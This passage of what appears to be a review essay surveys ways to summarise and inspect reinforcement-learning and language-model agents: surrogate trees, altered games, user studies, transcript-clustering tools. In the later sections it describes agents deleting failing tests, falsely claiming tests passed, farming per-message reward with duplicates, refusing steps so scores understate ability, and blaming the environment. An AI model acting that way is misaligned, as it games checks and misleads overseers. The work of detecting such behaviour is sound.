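This evidence is stronger than that from the Pong tree in one respect, because a SYMPOL tree is the policy itself and there is no risk that a fitting algorithm has picked the wrong one of two correlated features. If none of the tree's tests uses the goal, the agent can't react to it, and a reader can tell this without running any altered levels. A feature's absence from a surrogate is much weaker evidence, because the network may still use that feature.

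The fault was not hard to predict, however, because the designers of DistShift built it to test for misgeneralisation. Marton and colleagues chose it to show that a readable tree can reveal the problem. They argue that without such a tree, a developer would need outside tools or complex test cases, but the test case here only involved moving the goal.

### Would altered games have found the same faults?

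Delfosse and colleagues describe the fault in Pong as previously unknown, but an altered opponent had exposed it three years earlier in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Neuwirth and Riley, 2021), without any summary being extracted. Neuwirth and Riley wanted to build an exhibit where visitors could play Pong against a neural network. They wrote their own version of the game and trained pixel-based agents against a scripted opponent that, like the Atari one, always followed the ball.

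After about 6,000 rounds of training, the agents often won with the full 21 points. But against a person, or a script that followed the ball only when it was approaching, they did no better than random play. Neuwirth and Riley suggested that the agents had been using the opponent's paddle as an extra sign of where the ball was. In another experiment, they enlarged the ball from 2 pixels across to 6, and an agent learned to play well enough to compete with a person. This fits their explanation, because an agent has less reason to rely on the opponent's paddle when the ball is easier to detect.

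The other faults would also have been easy to find without a summary:

| Game | A check that needs no summary |
|---|---|
| Pong | Play against an opponent that moves differently |
| Kangaroo | Watch a game, or count completed levels |
| Seaquest | Watch a game, or count rescued divers |
| DistShift | Move the goal |

Kohler and colleagues confirm this for two games. The features that mattered most to their programs did not reflect the intended goal, and the agents they watched were fighting monkeys in Kangaroo and sharks in Seaquest. Researchers also altered environments and found the CoinRun agent's habit of running to the right and, in 2026, the preference for shape over colour in Brown and Young's mazes.

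Blüml and colleagues applied this approach on a much larger scale. By then, HackAtari offered more than 220 variations on over 30 games. Most make a game easier for people, or at least no harder. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, one variation stops all the cars. A variation on Kangaroo removes the deadly monkeys and coconuts, and one on Space Invaders shifts the player's shields sideways by as little as one pixel.

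Testing agents on games that people find easier rules out added difficulty as the reason for a failure. To check how people cope with the changes, Blüml and colleagues recruited 128 volunteers. Each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. The volunteers adapted far better than the agents did.

The agents played about 30 variations of 17 games, and every type of agent lost a significant part of its score. SCoBots lost the least, about 20 per cent overall. IMPALA, an agent with a more elaborate network, still scored above human experts on average. The results for SCoBots may be due more to their object-based inputs than to their trees, and they don't show that anyone found a fault by reading a tree.

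Blüml and colleagues go further and argue that altering the environment is the only way to show explicitly that a neural network relies on a shortcut. This seems right for a surrogate tree, because the tree can only suggest which shortcut to look for. The claim doesn't hold for a policy like the DistShift tree, where a reader can see the shortcut in the policy itself.

A lower score in an altered game doesn't identify the cause. If an agent stops crossing the road in Freeway when the cars stand still, it may have relied on a misleading cue, or it may have learned a good rule for moving traffic, such as waiting for a car to pass, that never lets it cross when nothing moves. Blüml and colleagues treat the general pattern of failure as evidence of shortcuts, but each variation still needs its own explanation.

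An inspector also has to think of the right alteration. Even in Pong, they could change the size, speed or movement of the ball or either paddle. The SCoBots tree pointed to the opponent's paddle. In the warehouse example, few inspectors would think of moving a lamp, but a tree that tests for bright light would suggest it.

### What a fairer test would look like

None of these studies was blind, because the researchers knew what the agents ought to do in each game and had a manual or task description to compare with the behaviour. The Pong result comes closest to a discovery because the tree surprised its readers, although Neuwirth and Riley had found the same fault earlier.

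Published cases also leave out false alarms. An inspector may spend days on a strange rule that turns out to be harmless, or that exists only in the surrogate, like the fault in Bastani and colleagues' toy Pong tree. Without a count of such cases, readers cannot tell how often an odd-looking rule points to a real fault in the agent.

In a fairer test, researchers would plant faults in some agents and leave others sound. They would give one group of inspectors the summaries, another the simulator, and a third both, with equal time for each group. They could then compare how many faults each group found and how many sound agents it wrongly rejected.

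### Faults found through text

The cases above began with a tree, a program, a ranking of features or an altered game, not a description in ordinary language. The text experiments described earlier don't provide an example of a fault found from such a description either. Admoni and colleagues deliberately gave one agent a narrow view and made another act at random, Zhang and colleagues wrote their agents' policies by hand, and the user who asked TalkToAgent about the water tanks already knew about the problem.

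Pong would be difficult for a language model to summarise, because the model might well describe the agent as following the ball, as a person would. CART splits on whichever feature best separates the recorded actions, regardless of how a person would play. This can produce a misleading tree when two features are correlated, but it is also why the opponent's paddle appeared in the tree where nobody expected it.

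## Do people who read a summary understand the agent better?

The researchers who spotted the opponent's paddle in the Pong tree had built the agent and its features themselves. Most inspectors will read a summary that somebody else made, so it matters what people who didn't build the agent learn from it.

Someone who has read a summary of the warehouse robot could rate the summary for clarity, predict where the robot will go with its battery at 28 per cent, pick this robot out of three on video, or notice that it takes the forklift ramp when its battery is nearly flat. An inspector's job is to notice behaviour like the robot's use of the ramp, but most experiments have measured one of the other three tasks. Doing well on one task doesn't guarantee doing well on another. "The robot always takes the main aisle" is easy to read, and anyone who believes it will correctly predict 99 per cent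 of the robot's steps in the earlier example, but they won't suspect that it ever takes the ramp.

### Which summaries people prefer

Admoni and colleagues recruited 200 people online to compare SySLLM's text with a HIGHLIGHTS video reel of the same agent. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check or finished in less time than the videos took to play, which left 192. Participants watched two minutes of full episodes, then saw both summaries in an order that varied between groups, and rated each from 1 to 7 for qualities such as clarity, completeness and accuracy. The text scored higher on every quality, and 75.5 per cent of participants thought it was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour.

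Some participants said they had to interpret the video themselves, whereas the text provided an interpretation. One had seen the agent turn at apparently random corners and liked the text because it explained why. This advantage is doubtful because the language model worked only from records of behaviour, so any reason it gave for a turn was an inference.

People don't always prefer text. In *Why?* (2021), all ten participants preferred the pictures in PolicyExplainer, a visual tool, to text explanations. Several found the text wordy, and one gave up on it. This doesn't contradict the earlier result in favour of text, since people may like a fluent paragraph and dislike a long-winded one. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), 82 people chose between pairs of explanations and preferred those that covered the agent's strategy and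 gave plenty of information. This suggests that people want an account of the whole policy, but not that it would help them understand the agent better.

Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate Pong policies from INTERPRETER, SCoBots, NUDGE (which writes policies as logical rules) and INSIGHT (which writes them as polynomial equations). They rated how well they could see which features mattered, how the policy used each one, and whether the agent chose the right action for the right reasons. INTERPRETER's Python programs were rated highest on all three.

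These ratings show only that the practitioners believed they had the abilities in question. An INTERPRETER program for Pong contained the misleading reference to the opponent's paddle, so the researchers could have counted how many practitioners noticed that line. The count would have been more useful to an inspector than the ratings. Kohler and colleagues describe the study as limited and recommend repeating it with people outside machine learning.

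### Telling agents apart

Admoni and colleagues did follow their ratings with a test. Each participant received either texts or video reels, and had to decide which of three 20-second videos showed the agent in the summary. The three questions covered the agent with the wide view, the agent that acts at random and the agent that sees only a 3 by 3 block:

| Agent in the summary | Odds ratio between text and video | p-value |
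|---|---|---|
| Wide view | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| 3 by 3 view | 1.39 | 0.39 |

An odds ratio of 1 means both groups did equally well. One format had better results on two questions and the other on the third, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Both groups did better than random guessing.

Admoni and colleagues write in their abstract that SySLLM's summaries "match or surpass" the videos at this task, but the accuracy figures don't support "surpass". Even "match" overstates the result, because a test can fail to detect a real difference. The test statistic implies that the true ratio for the first question could plausibly lie anywhere from well below a half to above 1. The only significant difference was in confidence on the third question, where people who had read the text were surer of their answers (p = 0.0008) but not significantly more accurate.

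The agents were also unusually easy to tell apart, since one of them acted at random. For one question out of three, participants had already watched two minutes of the agent and seen both of its summaries during the rating task, which gave them an extra advantage. An inspector may have a harder task, such as distinguishing a sound agent from one that behaves identically until its battery runs low.

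### Predicting the next action

Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Simulatable Machine Learning*, compared trees, programs and text directly. Their agent drove a simulated car on a three-lane motorway. They recruited 231 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave each person one of four descriptions of the car's policy. One was a decision tree and another was a program of `if` and `else` statements. The third was a plain-English account of the tree, and the fourth was a version of that account with simpler wording and indentation. The experiment had four steps:

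1. Watch a one-minute video of the car.
2. Watch four eight-second clips. After each, choose what the car will do next from five options, and give a confidence rating.
3. Do the same prediction tasks again with the description to hand.
4. Fill in a questionnaire about usefulness, ease of use and trust.

The researchers counted the correct answers in step 3. They also computed a score that rewards improvement and penalises misplaced confidence:

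$$\text{score} = \sum_{n=1}^{4} c_{2n}\,\delta_{2n} - \sum_{n=1}^{4} c_{1n}\,\delta_{1n}$$

Here $c$ is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1, and $\delta$ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The subscript 1 marks answers given without the description, and 2 marks those given with it. Suppose someone gets two of the four clips right without the description, always with a confidence of 0.6. Those answers add up to 0. With the description they get three right, always with a confidence of 0.8. Those answers add up to 2.4 − 0.8 = 1.6, so their score is 1.6.

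People predicted best with the tree, but they found the simplified text more useful:

| Difference from the simplified text | Tree | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction score | +2.5 | +1.4 |
| Rated usefulness | −29 | −48 |

People got about 1.3 more of the four clips right with the tree than with the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than with the original text. They rated the program harder to use than any other description, even though it contained the same logic as the tree. One participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task, and another said it made them doubt their first answer.

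These results depended on the reader's background. People with little experience of computer science predicted better with the simplified text than with the tree or the program. With more experience, the advantage shifted towards trees and programs. A study that recruits only programmers could therefore rank the forms differently from one that recruits warehouse managers. The differences in the table come from a regression that accounts for readers' experience, so they aren't simple averages over all 231 people.

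The ratings also depended on how the one-minute video at the start ended. In one version the car reached the finish line and in the other it crashed, although the same policy was driving in both. People who saw the car finish had a better attitude towards the explanation, but they didn't predict the car's actions any better.

The comparison gave the tree an advantage, because the tree was the car's actual policy, whereas the text was a description of the tree, and any detail the writer left out or blurred could have led readers to a wrong prediction. The trees were also small, with at most four levels and 15 boxes. A distilled tree with hundreds of leaves might not help people.

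Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, report the same pattern for a self-driving car on a motorway. People rated language as more usable, but a tree gave them a better understanding of the car's decisions. Computer science experience and the video's outcome again made a difference. A journal version, *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, followed in 2024. The design is so similar to the earlier one that the data may come from the same experiment, so these papers don't count as independent confirmation.

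Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023), in *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study Measuring Diverse Explainability*, found that some participants had strong preferences that differed from the overall pattern, and they recommend tailoring explanations to the person. But tailoring to preference alone would be risky, because people can prefer a form that leaves them worse at predicting what the agent will do.

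### When an explanation makes predictions worse

Zhang and colleagues tested how well 29 participants could predict the agent's moves in their search-and-rescue game. Each participant watched part of a game, predicted the agent's next move, read an explanation of its current action and then predicted again. The explanations included texts that GPT-4 wrote from the tree path or from recorded behaviour, a plain template list of the tests on the path, and explanations by a human expert. In a separate task, participants compared explanations in pairs and chose the more helpful one.

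| Tree-path text compared with | Odds of a correct prediction | Which one people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.0 times as high | not compared |
| Text from recorded behaviour | 14.2 times as high | no significant difference |
| Template list of tests | 18.1 times as high | the tree-path text |
| Expert's explanation | no significant difference | the expert's explanation |

The first three rows suggest that the text from recorded behaviour and the template list could leave readers worse off than no summary at all. If people are right half the time with no explanation, their odds of being right are 1. The tree-path text raises the odds to 4, so people are right 80 per cent of the time. With the text from recorded behaviour, the odds are 4.0/14.2, or about 0.28, and people are right only 22 per cent of the time. With the template list, they are right 18 per cent of the time.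 This arithmetic is rough because the three comparisons may not come from the same statistical model, but it's a good reason to include a group with no summary in any such study.

The template did poorly even though its list contained the same tests that GPT-4 received. A reader of the list has to work out what the agent is trying to do from sometimes more than 30 tests, whereas GPT-4 had already done this in its text. An accurate description can therefore fail because nobody has picked out the part that matters.

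People liked the text from recorded behaviour about as much as the tree-path text, but predicted far less well with it. They preferred the expert's explanations to the tree-path text, but didn't predict significantly more accurately with the expert's. False statements in an explanation also had no significant effect on their predictions. The participants were university students, and each explanation concerned a single decision, so these results provide little evidence of how well people would predict from a summary of the whole policy.

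### Summaries of a team

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) covers teams of agents that each act on their own limited view. For each episode, its method draws a Hasse diagram, a graph of the team's tasks and the agents that did them. An arrow means that one task came before another. If no path connects two tasks, their order is uncertain, because each agent's record covers only its own work.

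In the first of two user studies, 20 people read summaries made from these diagrams. The summaries covered the three most common plans in 100 episodes, using a table to show which robots did which tasks and a list of rules about the order of the tasks. For comparison, the same people read a set of flowcharts, one for each robot. They answered six questions using each format, such as whether one task must always come before another. On average, they got 4.25 right with the summaries and 3.1 with the flowcharts.

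Their ratings hardly reflected this. Participants rated seven qualities, including understanding, satisfaction and trustworthiness, and the new summaries scored significantly higher only on completeness. Participants gave these ratings after learning how many answers they had got right, but still showed no clear preference. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people found the flowchart layout more familiar.

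The second study had 21 participants and tested written answers to questions about when the robots do a task, why they don't do it, and what they do next. The new answers included both certain and uncertain conditions, for example that task A must come before task C and that task B may need to. The comparison answers included only the certain ones. Participants predicted significantly more of the team's behaviour correctly with the new answers for all three kinds of question, and this time they also rated the new answers higher on all seven qualities.

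People can therefore do better with the form they prefer, so an inspector can't assume that the most popular form is the least useful. But many of the questions were about cooperation and uncertain order, which the comparison versions barely covered. The studies show that people can use this information when they have it, not that a Hasse diagram works better than a tree or a paragraph with the same content.

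### Judging whether behaviour is safe

People can predict an agent's next move without judging whether it is acceptable. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people could make that judgement from written rules. Its 62 participants read rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid, then decided whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win. Winning meant reaching the flag and bringing it home without running into an opponent. The rules used signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for conditions that must hold throughout a period or at some point during it.

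The rules did not come from a trained agent, but the task is close to an inspector's, because the reader has to decide whether a precise description of behaviour excludes failure. Siu and colleagues had also reviewed 25 papers that claimed people could interpret rules in temporal logic, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

Each participant judged 30 cases from a pool of 60. A case could be valid, impossible (no plan could obey the rules) or unsafe (some plan obeyed the rules and still lost). The rules appeared as a formula, as indented English or as a decision tree.

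Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the cases in the pool were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent.

The format made no significant difference to accuracy, though participants tended to prefer the English version. Readers of that version didn't have to decode symbols, but they still had to work out what the rules allowed. Longer or more deeply nested rules weren't significantly harder either, although all the rules in the study were fairly short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

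Expertise helped a little. Thirteen participants were familiar with formal methods, the field that uses such notations to prove things about software and machines. The rank correlation between familiarity and accuracy was 0.28, which accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in accuracy ranks, and some of the experts still scored poorly.

Confidence was an even weaker guide to whether participants were right. They were only very slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong (Cohen's d = 0.09). Those familiar with formal methods were very confident either way, so an employer could have learned almost nothing from an expert's certainty that a set of rules was safe.

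The most important result for inspection is that people were usually right when the rules were valid but usually wrong when the rules allowed the team to lose. The second effect was large (d = −1.12). Siu and colleagues suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

The warehouse robot shows how this can happen. Suppose its rules are "reach the charger at some point in the next 30 steps" and "stay off the ramp for the first 10 steps". A reader can easily picture a robot that obeys both rules and drives safely to the charger. To find the flaw, they have to picture one that obeys both rules but goes down the ramp on step 11. Nothing in the rules suggests that possibility, so the reader has to deliberately look for ways the robot could fail.

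A policy written as a tree or program may be easier to judge than a set of STL rules. The rules leave many plans open, while a tree or program usually gives one action for each state, so a reader can at least follow a single case to the end. But an inspector who wants to know whether the robot ever takes the ramp still has to search for a state in which it does, and could stop searching too early, as with STL rules.

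Siu and colleagues propose three remedies. Readers could compare several sets of rules and pick out the valid one, or see example runs alongside the rules. They could also practise finding violations, as auditors do in training. Siu and colleagues did not test these remedies in their experiment. They also caution against applying their 45 per cent figure directly to real inspections, where people would know the system better and mistakes would have consequences.

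### Planted faults and time limits

None of the studies above planted a fault in a trained agent and gave readers a fixed time to find it. The STL study comes closest, because some of its rules permitted failure, but its participants judged rules rather than a summary of a learned policy.

The best form of summary may depend on how much time the reader has. A paragraph takes a minute or two to read, while a tree with 200 leaves might take hours. A reader with ten minutes may learn more from the paragraph, but one with a whole day may learn more from the tree, because it can contain a rare branch that the paragraph omits. Boggess and colleagues recorded how long people took to answer and found little difference between their two kinds of summary, but that doesn't show what people would miss if they had to stop early.

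The proportion of sound agents in the test also matters. Half of the STL cases were faulty in some way, whereas an inspector may examine dozens of agents before finding a serious fault. People who expect to find nothing might approve even more faulty agents than the STL participants did. Siu and colleagues leave open how this expectation would combine with the tendency to say yes.

A convincing experiment would also need more people than most of the experiments above. Suppose 45 per cent of people find a planted fault without a summary and 65 per cent find it with one. If each person examines one agent, researchers need about 93 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They would need fewer people if each examined several agents, but each agent would need a different fault, because anyone who had found one fault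 would look for it again.

It's also unclear how readers respond to a wrong summary. In the motorway study the tree was the policy, so readers could always safely believe it. Researchers could run an experiment with surrogates, including some that show a fault the agent lacks and some that omit a real one, and record whether readers check the summary against the agent before they trust it.

Readers would need access to the agent to check an odd rule in its summary. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes the usual global explanations, including policy graphs and distilled trees, as static. Readers in the motorway study also had only a fixed description and some clips, so its results can't show how often readers with a simulator as well would find a real fault by following up an odd rule.

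## Do these methods work on complex agents, including those built on language models?

Most of the summaries described so far cover agents with inputs that are already named quantities, such as the speed of a lander or the height of a ball. A camera supplies only pixels, and an assistant that repairs software receives and produces text. Mistakes in translating the pixels or text into named features, categories or sentences end up in the summary.

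### When a feature is missing

Suppose a network playing Seaquest surfaces whenever the submarine's oxygen bar gets short, but the features given to the tree don't include the bar. The number of divers on board tends to rise during a long dive, so CART may use that to predict surfacing instead. An inspector would then conclude that the agent surfaces to rescue divers, with no warning that a feature is missing. If no other feature tracks the oxygen, the surfacing will look random and fidelity will fall, which at least warns the inspector that something is missing.

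The oxygen bar is easy to add. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) presents software that lists the objects in Atari games, and it can record a value such as an oxygen level along with an object's position. The maze walls in Ms. Pac-Man are harder. OCAtari leaves them out because it only counts small things that the player can interact with as objects. Leaving out the walls does no harm in Pong, because an agent can learn where the two fixed boundaries are. But in a maze, the danger from a ghost 20 pixels to the right depends on whether there is a wall in between. A tree that receives only positions would need separate tests for every corridor, and those tests would be useless in a different maze. The length of the shortest route to each ghost would be a much better feature, but somebody has to write the code that computes it.

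### Finding objects in a picture

OCAtari can avoid image recognition altogether by reading positions from the game's memory. Delfosse and colleagues compared this with SPACE and SPOC, two neural networks that find objects in images. The scores below are F1-scores out of 100, which fall with both missed objects and false detections:

| Game | SPACE | SPOC | Reading memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.4 | 90.5 | 87.4 |
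| Pong | 10.7 | 87.4 | 94.3 |
| Tennis | 3.6 | 40.2 | 99.3 |
| Average of seven games | 31.5 | 77.3 | 93.9 |

Reading the game's memory loses some points because the memory includes objects that are temporarily invisible, such as a ghost that has blinked out, while the reference list contains only what is visible in the frame. A warehouse robot has no such memory to read, so its developers depend on detectors like the other two.

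Detectors can also mislabel objects. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) reports that its detector labelled many of the fir trees in Skiing as the player. A rule that begins "if the player is left of the flag" may then depend on the position of a fir tree.

Some agents tolerate imperfect detection. In their work on SCoBots, Delfosse and colleagues hid each object 5 per cent of the time and shifted positions at random, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Neural networks trained on these noisy object lists played about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. The test did not cover the decision trees, which may be more fragile because the short trees that worked best on Atari rely on differences between positions. If two positions each have an independent error of 3 pixels, their difference has an error of $\sqrt{3^2+3^2}$, or about 4.2 pixels,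 which is a quarter of the height of a Pong paddle.

### Asking a vision-language model for the features

A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, can name features without special training. In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) used one to train agents with a concept bottleneck, in which one network turns the image into named concepts such as "the door is open" and a second chooses the action from those concepts alone. The concept network needs labelled examples. LICORICE reduces their number by training several concept networks and requesting labels for the images on which the networks disagree most. With correct labels, 300 were enough for two grid worlds and 5,000 for Pong, where an earlier method used about 10 million.

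Ye and colleagues then had GPT-4o supply the labels:

| Task | Labels that were wrong | Reward, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| DynamicObstacles | 13% | 88% |
| DoorKey | 30% | 83% |
| Boxing | 82% | under 25% |
| Pong | 87% | under 25% |

The Pong figure may look worse than it is, because a label counted as correct only if it exactly matched the true value, out of hundreds of possible values, and some values can't be read from a single frame. In Boxing, though, an answer within 5 pixels counted as correct.

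A concept bottleneck lets an inspector change one concept and see whether the action changes. In one DoorKey example, correcting the "door open" concept alone changed the agent's action. This shows that the agent uses the concept, but the concept's name may be misleading. If the network has learned from labels that are wrong 30 per cent of the time, it sometimes marks the door as open when it is shut.

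Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *See, Symbolize, Act*, had three models list the objects in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. On frames chosen to be difficult, Claude Sonnet 4 had an F1-score of 0.715, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.189 and GPT-4o 0.124. All three have since been superseded, so these scores are poor evidence about current models. The effect of image size is a more lasting result. Enlarging the frames from 160 by 210 pixels to 1280 by 720 raised Claude's average score from 0.31 to 0.68.

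Baghel and Chopra also had the models play the games. All three played better when they received a correct list of objects with each picture. In Space Invaders, using its own list raised Claude's score from 80 to 150 but lowered GPT-4o's from 130 to 65. These are averages of only two runs, but they suggest that a model can play worse with a bad list than with no list.

The same applies to a captioner that prepares records for a written summary. If it misses the ball in a third of the frames, the language model that reads the captions may report that the agent often moves for no reason. An inspector should therefore compare a sample of captions with the original images before reading the summary.

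### Why a tree no longer fits

An agent built on a language model seems to avoid this problem, since its records are already text. It might receive a bug report, open some files, run a command, read the output and edit the code. Its state is the whole conversation so far, and its action can be any message or tool call (a request to run software).

A decision tree needs the same features in every state, but the conversations of an agent built on a language model have no fixed list of features. Its actions are also hard to compare. Two commands can do the same job with no words in common, and the usual measure of fidelity would count them as a mismatch, though an inspector would call them the same behaviour. A single extra character can also turn a harmless command into one that deletes a folder.

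The inspector therefore has to sort steps into categories first. A tree could then predict the next category from the earlier ones, but a finite-state model suits long tasks better because it shows the order of the steps, as Topin and Veloso's policy graphs do. Counts of labelled behaviours and written summaries also suit these records.

### ATLAS: from transcripts to a finite-state model

Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, use a language model to find the categories and a conventional algorithm to find the structure. They tried the method on an agent that tests computers for security weaknesses. An invented agent that repairs software makes the steps easier to follow:

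1. Record the agent on the same task several times. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used 20 runs of up to 20 steps.
2. Give the steps from all the runs to a language model, which proposes a category for each action and each result. Opening a file might become "read code", with the result "discovery, cause of bug".
3. Have the model merge categories that mean the same, such as "read code" and "inspect source".
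4. Have it go through each run again and replace every step with a pair of categories from the merged list.
5. Give the shortened runs to Alergia, an algorithm that builds a finite-state model with a probability on each arrow.

Alergia first arranges the runs as a branching diagram, in which runs share a path until they differ. It then merges points after which the agent behaves similarly. This lets the model represent some of the agent's memory. Suppose the repair agent edits the code the first time a test fails, but deletes the test after the third failure. Both situations have the label "run tests, failure". Counting which label follows which would mix them together, while Alergia can keep them as two states.

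Whether it does so depends on how many runs there are. In its standard form, Alergia treats two points with the same label as different only if the share of visits followed by some next step differs by more than

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{\alpha}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right)$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of visits and $\alpha$ sets how strict the test is. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and ten visits to each point, the threshold is 0.86. If the agent deletes the test after 1 of 10 first failures and 8 of 10 third failures, the difference is only 0.7. Unless their later steps differ enough, Alergia merges the two points, and the model shows the agent deleting the test 45 per cent of the time after any failure. With 100 visits to each, the threshold falls to 0.27 and the two states stay separate.

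An inspector can read a strategy from the finished model by following the arrows from the start to success. A loop that the agent seldom leaves shows where it gets stuck. In one published model, once the agent had found everything it needed, it finished the task immediately in only 30 per cent of cases and otherwise kept exploring. It also repeatedly produced malformed commands. If all 20 runs reached the point where the agent could have finished, 30 per cent means six runs, and the true share could plausibly be from about 15 to 50 per cent.

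The full models are too large to take in at a glance, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues shortened them. For one task they kept only the shortest paths to success, which reduced the model from 57 states to 7. For another they kept the most likely transitions and merged each group of states the agent could cycle through, which reduced the model from 41 states to 7. One merged group included a step important for success, so a reader of the short version could miss part of that step's role.

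Both ways of shortening tend to keep successful behaviour, and the second also removes unlikely steps. An inspector could use the same procedure with a bad result, such as "test deleted", and keep the paths that lead to it. Even then, a sample of 20 runs has a 36 per cent chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in one run in 20.

The main evidence that the learned models are useful comes from giving them to a smaller language model as a guide. With their step-by-step advice, the smaller model completed 23 of 60 attempts, compared with 1 of 60 on its own. The learned models clearly contain information about how to do the tasks, but they may still describe the original agent inaccurately. A direct check would compare the probabilities on the arrows with a fresh set of runs. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also used the same language model to perform the tasks and to categorise the steps, so whatever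 caused a mistake in a task may also have caused that step to be miscategorised. The team plans to study whether people can understand the learned models.

### Summarising a whole training run

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set out to describe how an agent's behaviour changed during training. The agent, built on the language model Qwen3-235B, learned to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate by message and may break their promises. The written summaries came from three steps:

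1. Gemini 2.5 Flash shortened the record of each game from about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 10,000.
2. It then combined the summaries of 36 games from the same batch of training into a single text of about 10,000 tokens.
3. Claude Opus 4.5 read these batch summaries and proposed hypotheses about what had changed.

Each batch summary is about 1/180 the length of the original records, so it may easily omit a habit that appears in only one game.

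Yan and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into many features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing. They ran the game records through a different model, Gemma, so they didn't need to look inside the trained agent. They then searched for features that became more or less common over time, and had a language model describe them and group similar ones. From one group, they found that the agent had increasingly adopted the manner of Napoleon.

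Three experts rated a selection of the hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them. Language models then tried to tell which of two passages came from later in training, with and without the hypothesis. The last column gives the hypotheses that significantly improved their answers:

| Source of hypotheses | Rated helpful by experts | Improved the models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Written summaries | 90% | 3 of 14 (21%) |
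| Single features | 63% | 9 of 20 (45%) |
| Grouped features | 85% | 26 of 29 (90%) |

The experts liked the hypotheses from written summaries best, but these did worst in the test, partly because each passage was only 250 tokens long. For example, one hypothesis was that the agent proposed pacts while secretly planning to attack the same players, and a passage that short is unlikely to contain both the proposal and the plan to attack.

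The test also favoured behaviours that are easy to spot. For a hypothesis that a behaviour grew more common, the later passage came from examples containing that behaviour, while the earlier one was random. A model could then pick the right passage even if the behaviour had not become more common. Yan and colleagues repeated the test with two random passages and found a similar average improvement, about 7 or 8 percentage points, but they don't list the grouped features separately in that comparison.

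Thirty-two people then did the task. Their accuracy rose by 52 percentage points with a hypothesis about dividing the map into spheres of influence, and by 35 with the one about imperial role-play. It fell by 28 with a hypothesis about switching to foreign languages, partly because some pairs of passages contained no foreign language. The only hypothesis from written summaries that helped was that the agent increasingly turned against Germany. Each hypothesis received only about 15 answers, so the individual figures are rough.

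In another check, an untrained agent scored 14 per cent higher when its instructions included ten of the grouped-feature hypotheses. Yan and colleagues report a p-value of 0.006, which matches 20 games per condition, but they describe running ten. If the printed spreads are standard deviations, ten games per condition give a p-value just above 0.05.

The most useful findings for an inspector are two faults. The agent earned 0.02 points for each message it sent during part of the game, and one feature showed that it was sending duplicates. While looking into this, the researchers found that it was also writing duplicate diary entries, for which it earned nothing. They confirmed both with a keyword search. In a second training run that failed to improve, another feature showed that the agent had not learned to use the tool for ending a phase of the game. The difference from the successful run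 appeared at batch 6, three batches before the rewards diverged.

### Reading thousands of transcripts

Other tools help people find the transcripts worth reading. In *Hodoscope* (2026), a language model describes the general purpose of each action, so searches for a function in two different programs both become "search for relevant function definition". Software then groups similar actions. Without these descriptions, it tends to group actions by the program the agent was working on. The original records stay available, so a person can check the actions in any group.

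*TraceDance* (2026) applies a similar idea to 20,000 real sessions with two agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw. A language model writes one short phrase for the subject of each session and another for the type of task. An algorithm then sorts each set of phrases into 20 groups, and a stronger model names the groups and checks that they make sense. The groups average 1,000 sessions each, so something that happens in ten sessions will rarely get its own group. When a session was long enough that the agent's software condensed the conversation, the phrases describe only the part before that happened.

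A fixed list of categories makes it easier to compare agents. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers one with 10 broad actions, 46 narrower ones and 120 detailed categories, which software can apply to transcripts. TraceDance lists 28 kinds of behaviour, including blaming the environment for a failure the agent caused. But a behaviour without a category will go unrecorded or end up under the wrong heading, which is the same drawback as with Seaquest's oxygen bar.

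*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes a model that scored unexpectedly low on a security exercise. When the researchers read transcripts of some low-scoring attempts, they found that the model had sometimes refused to carry out key steps or stopped halfway, so the score understated what it could do. They searched for typical refusal phrases to see how common this was, but some clear refusals contained none of them. A language model may recognise refusals that a keyword search misses, and the guide recommends that a person review what such scanners find.

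A summary is easier to check when each statement cites its evidence. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents, instructs the model to give an exact quotation and a step number for every event or behaviour, and to leave out anything it can't support this way. A program can then confirm that each quotation appears in the record, which rules out invented quotations but not misinterpretations of real ones.

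### The agent's own account

A transcript often contains the agent's own explanations, and a summary can easily repeat them as fact. A summary could accurately quote the repair agent as writing "I ran the tests and they all passed" even if the agent never ran them, so the inspector should look for the tool call and its output. Reasoning that an agent writes before each action needs the same caution. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues add that this reasoning describes one run and doesn't necessarily explain the agent's wider strategy.

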